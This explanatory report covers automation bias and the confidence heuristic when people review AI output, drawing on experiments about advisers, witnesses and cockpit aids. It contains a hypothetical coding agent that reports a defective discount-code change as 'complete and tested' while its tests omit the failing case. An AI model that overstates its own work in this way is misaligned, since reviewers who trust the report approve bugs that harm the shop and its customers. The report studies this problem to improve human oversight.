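# Automation Bias and Belief in Confident Claims When People Review AI Output

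## What it means to review AI output, and how errors of review are counted

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output in place of one's own search for evidence, and to make errors as a result. The confidence heuristic is the tendency to judge a claim more likely to be right because it is stated confidently. Psychologists described both before today's AI chatbots appeared, but they matter more now that people spend part of the working day checking AI output. For example, a programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into use, or a doctor weighs a diagnosis that a program suggested. The reviewer is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, and measuring how well reviewers do this takes some care.

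### A pull request from a coding agent

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers enter discount codes at checkout. The agent submits its change and reports in a short summary that discount codes now work at checkout and that the change is complete and tested. The agent did write tests, and the code passes all of them. One test applies a valid code to an order and another tries an expired code, but no test enters the same code twice. A customer who does that gets the discount twice, and one who keeps re-entering the code may end up paying nothing. The programmer has to decide whether to accept the change into the shop's program.

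Such an agent runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast amount of text, largely by having it predict the next word. The trained model can produce text, including program code. The same model writes both the discount feature and the favorable summary of it, so the summary is not an independent assessment.

A model by itself only produces text, but an AI agent can also act. *Trustworthy agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use while carrying out a task. The tools may include memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools, together with the code that connects them to the model, "scaffolding". The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents work with little or no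 human oversight, as in the shop, where nobody watched the agent choose its tests.

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, describes how its own coding agent works. A user assigns the agent an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent plans the work, opens a pull request, writes the code, runs the tests and asks for a review. If the reviewer leaves comments, the agent revises its work, and this repeats until the reviewer approves.

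A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a program. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for a pull request shows the description and any discussion, the successive saved steps of the work, the results of automated checks such as tests, and the "diff", a display of the changed lines. In code review, a reviewer examines the proposal before the merge and can comment, approve, or request further changes. GitHub's *Reviewing changes in pull requests* notes that a project's administrators can require approval before merging.

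The materials a reviewer sees differ greatly in how useful they are as evidence. The description is the agent's own account, and it can list changes that the code does not contain, although Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, call descriptions the primary channel between agent and reviewer. Test results are facts about the code, but only about the cases the agent chose to test. The discount bug shows up only in the diff, where no line checks whether the customer has already used the discount code. To find it, the programmer has to wonder, without any prompt from the material under review, what happens when someone enters a code twice.

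### Four outcomes

AI output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it (a request for changes counts as a rejection). The four possible outcomes are catching wrong output, missing it, accepting right output, and rejecting right output needlessly. The terms for these outcomes come from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer, human or machine, can tell a signal from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "hit" for rejecting wrong output and "false alarm" for rejecting right output, and the terms have those meanings here. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses "hit" for following correct AI advice and "false alarm" for following incorrect advice, so hit rates from different papers may measure different things.

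Two of the four outcomes are errors. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines both terms this way for AI advice in general. The programmer who approves the discount change overrelies on the agent. If the change had been correct, sending it back would have been underreliance and would have caused a delay and unnecessary rework.

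Both terms describe what people do, not what they feel. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* and distinguish overreliance from trust. A programmer may distrust the agent and still approve its work because the release is due that afternoon. Ibrahim and colleagues also define overreliance more broadly than this report does, including cases where a person hands over a task they should have kept.

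Readers also can't tell from a count of overreliance what caused it. The count includes both the programmer who approved without opening the diff and the one who read every line twice but didn't think of the repeated code. Automation bias might explain the first case, but in the second, the bug may just have been hard to find.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Take 100 AI-written changes, of which 10 are defective and 90 are sound. Two reviewers go through all of them.

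| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, rejected (caught) | 4 | 1 |
| Defective, approved (missed) | 6 | 9 |
| Sound, approved | 81 | 78 |
| Sound, rejected | 9 | 12 |
| **Total approved** | **87** | **87** |

Reviewers A and B each approve 87 changes and reject 13, so a manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell them apart. But 6 of the changes A approved are defective, about 7%, compared with 9 of B's, about 10%. Since 10% of all the changes were defective before review, the ones B approved are no less likely to be defective than unreviewed ones. B caught one defect, while rejecting 13 changes at random would catch 1.3 on average.

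The approval rate does not measure vigilance, because a reviewer with a low rate may be rejecting the wrong things, and a high rate may be appropriate when most of the work is sound. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the person's difficulty in telling one situation from another as a separate source of loss. Raees and Papangelis similarly object to using agreement with an AI system to measure good reliance, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the system was right or whether its advice changed anyone's mind.

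Overall accuracy is no better as a measure, because a reviewer who approved all 100 changes without reading them would be right 90 times and score higher than both A and B. A makes the right decision on 85 changes and B on 79, so accuracy does rank those two correctly.

The approval rate is useful in practice because anyone can look it up. Filling in the rest of the table requires knowing which changes are defective, and in ordinary work nobody knows that at the time of the review, because a missed bug looks like a sound change until it causes trouble. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting known errors.

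### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

A and B differ in sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells wrong output from right output. The other quantity in signal detection theory is the acceptance threshold (often called the "criterion" or "response bias"), which is how much doubt a reviewer needs before rejecting something, whatever their sensitivity. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes both measures for people who oversee AI systems.

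The theory treats each change as leaving the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Defective changes raise more doubt on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, and one can picture them as two bell curves side by side along a scale of doubt. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The threshold is the point on the scale beyond which the reviewer rejects. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to the checking of AI-assisted work, the formulas are

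d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of wrong items that the reviewer catches, F is the share of right items that the reviewer rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold c is zero when it lies midway between the two peaks, and it is positive when the reviewer wants more doubt than that before rejecting.

Reviewer A caught 4 of 10 defective changes and rejected 9 of 90 sound ones, so H is 0.40 and F is 0.10. Their z values are −0.25 and −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 1.03. For B, H is 0.10 and F is 0.13, so d′ is about −0.17, where 0 is the score expected from guessing. These figures are rough because there were only ten defects to find. The formula also gives no finite value for a reviewer who caught none. A standard correction avoids this by adding one half to each count and one to each total. With it, d′ is still 1.03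 for A and is almost zero for B.

A's threshold, at 0.77, is fairly lenient. Suppose A hears that a bad bug got through last month and starts rejecting changes on weaker evidence, with the threshold at the midpoint between the curves. With the same sensitivity, A would catch about 7 of the 10 defects instead of 4, but would also reject about 27 of the 90 sound changes instead of 9. Someone looking only at the record of caught bugs would think A had become more skilled, though A is no better at reading code and now raises 18 more false alarms. Chen and colleagues make the corresponding complaint about accuracy scores, which can change because a reviewer sees the difference better or because the reviewer has grown more suspicious.

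Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how common defects are and on what each kind of error costs. The rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* is to reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong item as from a right one, where

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stake on a right item ÷ stake on a wrong item)

and the stake is the whole difference in value between handling that item well and handling it badly. In the example there are nine sound changes for every defective one. If the stakes are equal, β is 9, and A should reject only on strong evidence. If nine times as much hangs on a defective change, β falls to 1, which puts the best threshold at the midpoint. A's actual threshold works out at a β of about 2.2, the right choice if roughly four times as much hangs on a defective change as on a sound one. Leniency, then, is not in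 itself a sign of carelessness. No choice of threshold, however, would rescue B, who can't tell the two kinds of change apart.

### Calibration

The agent's summary of the discount change gave no confidence level, but an agent can state one, such as "90% sure that this is correct". Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which is that 80% of the answers to which a model assigns a probability of 80% should be right. The paper measures overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of right answers. If the summaries of all 100 changes expressed complete certainty, the agent's average confidence would be 100% against an accuracy of 90%, so it would be overconfident by ten percentage points.

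Overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others in an average, which hides both errors. A common remedy is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reviewer find defects. Suppose the agent marks each of the 100 changes "90% sure", and 90 are sound. Its calibration is perfect, but the reviewer cannot tell from the scores which ten are defective. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes calibration from failure prediction, which is whether right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Now suppose the agent marks 50 changes "98% sure", of which 49 are sound, and the other 50 "82% sure",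 of which 41 are sound. Calibration is still perfect, but nine of the ten defects are in the second group, so a reviewer short of time can check that group first.

Human reviewers, too, can be quite certain that changes are sound and be wrong more often than they think.

### How the two tendencies meet

An agent can write "complete and tested" above a defective change as easily as above a sound one. In the shop example, the phrase gives the programmer two reasons to stop looking. It sounds sure, which triggers the confidence heuristic, and it comes from an automated system that appears to have done the checking already, which invites automation bias. Either effect could lead the programmer to approve the bug in more than one way. The programmer might skim the diff because the summary seems to settle the matter, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or the programmer might read the diff as closely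 as ever, notice something odd about the discount code and let it go because the agent sounds so certain, which is a rise in the acceptance threshold.

The two tendencies can also operate separately. If a human colleague wrote the same confident summary, automation bias would play no part in whether a reviewer believed it. A busy programmer might also approve an agent's change because the automated tests passed, even if the agent had included a hesitant note that it had not tried every case.

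## Why confident statements are believed

People usually sound surer about things they know well, so a listener who cannot check a claim can treat the speaker's confidence as some evidence that it is true. The confidence heuristic is the habit of relying on this cue as a rule of thumb. It works as long as speakers sound less sure when they are more likely to be wrong.

### Two origins of the term

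Thomas and McFadyen introduced the term "confidence heuristic" in 1995, using a mathematical model rather than an experiment. In the model, two people make a decision together and both gain if it is a good one. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), by Pulford, Colman and colleagues, illustrates the idea with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and told her that one is much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava states her preference firmly, Ben goes along with it, and both eat well, even if Ava never explains her reasons.

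Thomas and McFadyen modeled speakers who express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and listeners who find a claim more persuasive when the speaker sounds surer. They showed that such people reliably reach the best joint decision, provided they want the same thing. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the customer does, but the dealer wants a sale, so the customer has little reason to believe a confident promise that the car will last another five years.

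Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used the same name for much the same idea without knowing of the earlier paper. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. For example, one forecaster might give a stock a 65% chance of rising and another 95%, and both would have picked the right side if it rose.

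The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which describes the research before its publication, reports that both advisers judged the same number of the 24 stocks correctly. Even so, two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct judgments the students thought each had made, even though the students had the record in front of them.

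### Better-informed partners

Pulford and colleagues point out that research of this kind has typically used imaginary decisions with no money at stake. It also leaves out the first half of Thomas and McFadyen's idea, that knowledge makes people confident. In three experiments, Pulford and colleagues studied each step from knowledge to confidence to persuasion, and paid participants for good decisions.

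In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick out a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the culprit, like those police produce from a witness's description, and could not see their partner's. On the key trials, one partner had a good likeness and the other had a poor one that did not closely resemble any of the photographs. They talked for up to two minutes, then each wrote down a choice. They earned 40 pence each if both chose the culprit, 20 pence each if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

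The partner with the good likeness prevailed on 61% of trials and the partner with the poor one on 32%. The partners disagreed on the remaining 7%. In a pilot study, students who worked alone with a poor likeness picked the culprit only 7% of the time. Students in the main experiment who had the same poor likeness picked the culprit 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Talking slightly lowered the accuracy of the better-informed students, who chose the culprit on 66% of trials, compared with 73% for students working alone with the same good likenesses.

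The second experiment gave 82 students the easier task of judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. Chance accounts for part of this, since there were only two shapes to choose from. Going by the pilot figures, partners who never spoke would both have chosen the better shape on roughly 48% of trials.

In the third experiment, with 78 students, some pairs talked face to face and others typed messages from separate rooms. The better-informed partner prevailed on 85% of trials, with no significant difference between talking and typing. Tone of voice and facial expression were therefore not necessary for the effect. This is relevant to AI output because much of it reaches reviewers as text. Researchers have since run experiments on the wording of AI answers too.

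The typed conversations were very short, and partners seldom discussed confidence openly. Usually the better-informed partner proposed an answer first. In the third experiment, students did so on 73% of the trials where they had the stronger evidence. But students who proposed first were more likely to persuade their partner even when their evidence was weak. Students with weak evidence were also more persuasive if they had dominant personalities and were less open to new experience, which suggests that a forceful manner can sometimes substitute for knowledge.

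Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence each partner had, not confidence itself, and students rated their confidence only after the conversation. In the photograph task, students also compared eyebrows and earrings, so some of the persuasion probably came from reasons. The shapes gave them much less to describe, which makes that task a better test of the heuristic. Only a design like Price and Stone's, in which the more confident adviser knows no more than the other, can isolate the effect of confidence.

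### When a sure answer deserves more trust

Suppose a colleague answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The colleague sounds sure in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Sounds sure | Sounds unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | **68** | **32** | **100** |

Of the 68 answers that sound sure, 56 (82%) are right, compared with 14 (44%) of the 32 that sound unsure. A listener therefore has good reason to trust the sure answers more. Ignoring how sure an answer sounds would mean treating every answer as 70% likely to be right.

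Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result:

odds that a sure answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers that sound sure ÷ share of wrong answers that sound sure)

The odds that any answer is right are 70 to 30. The ratio in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2, so the odds for a sure answer are 140 to 30, which is again 82%. That ratio measures all the information the listener can get from the colleague's confidence. It depends on how differently the colleague talks when right and when wrong, so sounding sure more often does not by itself make a colleague more informative.

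Now suppose the colleague starts to sound sure every time, to make a better impression. The ratio falls to 1, and a sure answer is right 70% of the time. A listener who still takes it to be 82% likely is 12 percentage points too trusting. The listener also loses a warning, because the answers that used to sound hesitant, and were wrong more often than right, now sound like the rest. Even if the colleague sounds sure in all the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a sure answer is still only right 74% of the time.

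Speakers vary in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police test an eyewitness's memory under proper conditions, an initial suspect identification made with high confidence is surprisingly accurate, and one made with low confidence is prone to error. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident, but on one standard measure their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as the nonexperts' did.

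Speakers may also have reasons to sound surer than they are. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reviews experiments in which advisers expressed more confidence when they were more eager to persuade. In one set of studies, two advisers competed to influence the same person, and an adviser became more overconfident after that person chose the rival.

### What a confident speaker loses by being wrong

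The calibration hypothesis is one explanation for why people admit doubt even though sounding sure can persuade listeners. Under this hypothesis, listeners care whether a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy, so a confident speaker loses credibility once listeners discover an error.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested this with fictional court cases. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes both experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left. Students found the sure witness more credible when there was no error, but the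 uncertain witness more credible when there was one.

Only about 12 students read each version, but a second experiment with 103 participants produced the same reversal. Two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible.

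Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) argue that listeners assume confidence is a valid sign of being right until they get evidence about the particular speaker. Setting that assumption aside seems to take some maturity. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six judged speakers by their confidence and accuracy, but only adults considered how well the two matched.

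Listeners may also forgive a confident error if the speaker had good grounds. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) gives the example of a witness who confidently identifies someone as the passenger in a car, unaware that the passenger was that person's identical twin. In the paper's first experiment, strong evidence of this kind restored trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong. In the second, participants lost trust in a confident speaker who had only weak evidence and was right by luck.

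The paper treats confidence as a commitment. A speaker who sounds sure gains influence now but risks a worse reputation later if they are wrong. This risk discourages bluffing only if somebody finds out about the errors.

### When checking costs something

Students in Price and Stone's study favored an overconfident adviser, but readers in Tenney's study turned against an overconfident witness. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the results differed because of how easily people could see whether the speaker was right.

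In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. For each photograph, participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a cash prize. The advice gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, for example "65% confident" that the weight was between 90 and 99 pounds. The researchers told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, but the advisers were fictional. Some had an average confidence of 95% and others 30%. Within each group, some were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five.

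Participants saw the true weight after each of those five photographs, and they rated advisers who were confident and wrong as the least credible. The average credibility rating was 4.00 for confident advisers who were right, 3.67 for unsure advisers who were right, 2.84 for unsure advisers who were wrong, and 2.23 for confident advisers who were wrong. Participants moved their first estimates 84% of the way toward the advice of accurate advisers and 54% of the way toward that of inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence had no significant effect on how far they moved.

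The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. Some participants learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and some could pay to find out. The table shows how far, on average, participants moved toward the advice.

| Feedback about the adviser | Toward confident advisers | Toward unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% of the way | 63% of the way |
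| None | 93% of the way | 60% of the way |
| Available at a price | 77% of the way | 54% of the way |

With free feedback, the difference between the columns was not statistically significant, and confident advisers who were wrong again received the lowest credibility ratings. With no feedback, confidence made advice more persuasive, and participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Confidence also made advice more persuasive when feedback had a price. Which hypothesis fits therefore depends on what the listener can find out.

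Participants got no feedback, so the adviser's stated confidence, 95% or 30%, was their only clue to the quality of the advice. Someone who hears "30% confident" has good reason to adjust their answer less, and the clue was worthless only because the experimenters had made it so. Participants who followed a confident adviser were therefore not necessarily gullible.

The results for paid feedback are the most relevant to people who review work. Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, half of the most that a participant could earn on that photograph. It arrived only after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. Participants bought it on about 22% of the occasions when they could. Those with an unsure adviser bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident adviser. The shares who bought it at least once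 were 53% and 35%. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often participants bought feedback.

People therefore follow an overconfident adviser's advice more and are less likely to look for evidence that would discredit it. In the discount-code example, the words "complete and tested" could have both effects on the programmer. The calibration hypothesis might predict that the programmer will trust the agent less after a confident claim turns out to be wrong, but this can happen only if the programmer learns of the error and connects it with the claim.

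Among participants who never bought feedback, those with confident advisers moved 83% of the way toward the advice, while those with unsure advisers moved 42%. Among buyers, the figures were 67% with confident advisers and 68% with unsure ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because participants chose whether to buy feedback, and the buyers may already have been more careful.

Participants' ratings of their advisers did not always match how far they followed the advice. When they had to pay for feedback, they did not rate confident advisers as significantly more credible, but they still moved their estimates further toward the advice those advisers gave. Sah and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect deliberate judgment, while changes in estimates also reflect influences that people do not notice. If so, a reviewer who sincerely reports being unimpressed by a confident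 tone may still be swayed by it.

### Judging a speaker without feedback

Listeners who never learn the right answer can still judge an adviser against their own opinion. If they feel certain of an answer and the adviser contradicts it, they can count that against the adviser, but if they were only guessing, they learn little from the disagreement.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) found that people can learn about advisers in this way. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, then heard a recorded adviser name a box, starting with "I'm sure" or "I think". The four advisers differed in accuracy and in calibration. Half the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback. Both groups came to value the accurate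 advisers and the calibrated ones.

Agreement carries information because two people who are both usually right will often give the same answer. If the listener is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The listener agrees more often with the better adviser, but the 8-point gap in agreement is much smaller than the 20-point gap in accuracy.

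The method fails when the listener and the adviser make the same mistakes, because the listener counts shared errors in the adviser's favor. Pescetelli and Yeung found such distortions in further experiments where the errors were correlated. For example, a programmer who has not thought of a customer entering a discount code twice won't notice when an agent's change overlooks the same case, and may trust the agent a little more next time.

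### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

Listeners may prefer confident advisers without disliking uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished an adviser's confidence in giving advice from the certainty of the advice itself. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a probability, a range of outcomes, or a statement that one event was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* quotes some of the wordings, such as a "57 percent chance" that the Chicago Cubs would win a game. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice.

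In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, the same researchers, Gaertig and Simmons (2023), looked at whether people follow such advice, as well as how they rate it. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports games. In ten studies, the advice came from a statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's best guess, for example that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, participants were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

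An adviser can therefore admit uncertainty without losing influence, as long as the admission is specific, such as a range. But the effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so giving a range can also make poor advice more persuasive.

Some listeners take great confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those with high scores tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless certainty seemed justified. Forecasters also appeared more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is consistent with the example of the colleague's 100 answers, where confidence was informative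 only while it varied. But variation helps only if the speaker sounds less sure about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Other reasons for believing a claim

Several other psychological effects can make people believe a claim, and more than one often contributes when the claim is stated confidently. Imagining cases that involve only one effect helps to tell them apart.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a statement more believable if one has encountered it before. Suppose a programmer reads in three documents that the shop's payment system blocks repeated discount codes. All three use the same neutral sentence, copied from one source. If the programmer believes the claim more after the third reading than after the first, repetition is responsible. The confidence heuristic would apply if the programmer read the claim only once but found it more convincing because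 it included the word "definitely".

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. People tend to treat ease as a sign of truth. This is a common explanation of the illusory truth effect, since repetition makes a sentence familiar and therefore easier to read. But a sentence can also be easy to read the first time. Suppose two programmers each read the same sentence about discount codes once, one in clear black type and the other in faint gray type. If the first programmer is more inclined to believe it, the cause is the legibility of the type, since the wording and its level of confidence are the same.

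Deference to authority depends on who is speaking. Suppose the shop's head of security writes, "I'm not certain, but I think this change is unsafe," and a trainee writes, "This change is definitely safe." A reviewer who sides with the head of security is deferring to authority, and one who sides with the trainee because of the word "definitely" is using the confidence heuristic. Woo reports that, on average, people move about 48% of the way toward an expert's advice and 32% toward an untrained adviser's. Woo also notes that high confidence persuades people more when the adviser has more expertise in the task, so the two influences can reinforce each other.

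The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed in the early 1990s that understanding a claim involves first accepting it. On this view, rejecting a false claim is a second step that takes effort, and a tired or distracted reader may never complete it. Gilbert and two colleagues tested the idea by showing people invented definitions of foreign words and then telling them whether each definition was true or false. When a second task interrupted people at that moment, they later tended to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. The confidence heuristic cannot explain this result, because the false definitions were worded no more confidently than the true ones. Other psychologists disagree with Gilbert and argue that readers who know something about the subject can reject a false statement as they read it. If Gilbert is right, a programmer who is interrupted while reading an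 agent's summary could end up believing even a claim that the agent worded hesitantly.

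## Automation bias and the evidence for it

Reviewers sometimes approve bad work just because an automated system has already produced an answer, regardless of how confident the answer sounds. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits, introduced the term "automation bias" for this tendency in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Roughly, people assume that they don't need to check something a computer has already checked.

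The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an automated system's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. A writer makes a commission error by changing a correctly spelled surname because a spell-checker flagged it. The same writer makes an omission error by typing "form" instead of "from" and not rereading the sentence because the spell-checker flagged nothing. The programmer who approves the discount-code change makes both errors, acting on the agent's wrong summary and missing a bug that the agent did not point out.

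Careful reviewers also miss errors that are hard to find, so a count of mistakes cannot demonstrate automation bias. An experiment has to give participants access to the correct information and show that those with an automated aid use that information less than those without one.

### The flight-simulation experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials.

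Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows averages per student.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
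| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

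The aid still improved performance overall. Participants who used it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Shorter accounts of the research make this easy to miss. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the total in Skitka's report. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) likewise treated the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

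The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the monitoring made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These correlations come from only 39 people, but they suggest that a person can doubt a system's accuracy and still leave the checking to it.

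In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which a "copilot" helped with the monitoring while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who worked alone. Telling students they must check every instruction made no significant difference either, which suggests that people don't skip checks simply because nobody has told them to check.

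Pilots make similar errors. In one simulation, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study also tended to falsely remember seeing cues that fitted the automated message. A reviewer's sincere report of having checked is therefore weak evidence that they did.

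### Attention and the work left to people

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why automation can make human errors of this kind more likely. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. One of those parts is watching the system for rare faults, which people do badly, especially over long sessions. Another is taking over when the system fails, which requires skills that fade once the machine does the everyday work. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster or from more information than an operator can handle, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

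Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010. Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, which is monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation calls for. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both come from how people allocate attention. Someone with several things to do takes attention away from the task that a reliable system seems to be handling. That person then misses problems the system fails to detect and follows its wrong recommendations without comparing them with other information.

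Experience can strengthen automation bias. The system is usually right, so a person who skips a check usually suffers no harm and becomes a little more likely to skip the next one. Researchers call this "learned carelessness". When the person notices a failure, trust drops and then recovers slowly.

Several findings support this account. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to do while they monitor. It falls sharply when the system's reliability varies over time, which gives people a reason to keep watching. Practice alone does not remove it. Attention can also lapse while a person is looking straight at the evidence, so someone may read a gauge that contradicts the computer and fail to take in what it shows. This might explain the pilots' false memories.

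In the flight simulation, students with and without the aid did not differ significantly in how well they followed the target. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have done better. Both groups also rated the session as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. Perhaps the students with the aid did not direct the attention they saved to anything in particular.

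### Preferring a machine's answer or skipping the check

People use "automation bias" for two ideas. One is that people prefer advice because a machine gave it. The other is that any ready-made answer, whether from a machine or a person, tends to replace a reviewer's own checking. Hiding that advice came from an AI system should reduce reviewers' errors if they favor machines. It will do little if the problem is ready-made answers, and a human colleague's verdict would then be just as risky.

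The flight simulation cannot settle this, because students had either a computer's advice or none. An experiment could settle it by separately varying whether people get advice and where they are told it came from. Suppose 300 programmers review the same set of changes, some of which contain a bug. One hundred get no advice. The other 200 see identical verdicts on each change, some of them wrong, but 100 are told the verdicts came from a colleague and 100 are told they came from an AI tool. The table shows invented results for the changes where the verdict was wrongly "no problems found".

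| Bugs missed if... | No verdict | Verdict from "a colleague" | Verdict from "an AI tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| only ready-made answers matter | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| only preference for machines matters | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| both matter | 30% | 50% | 60% |

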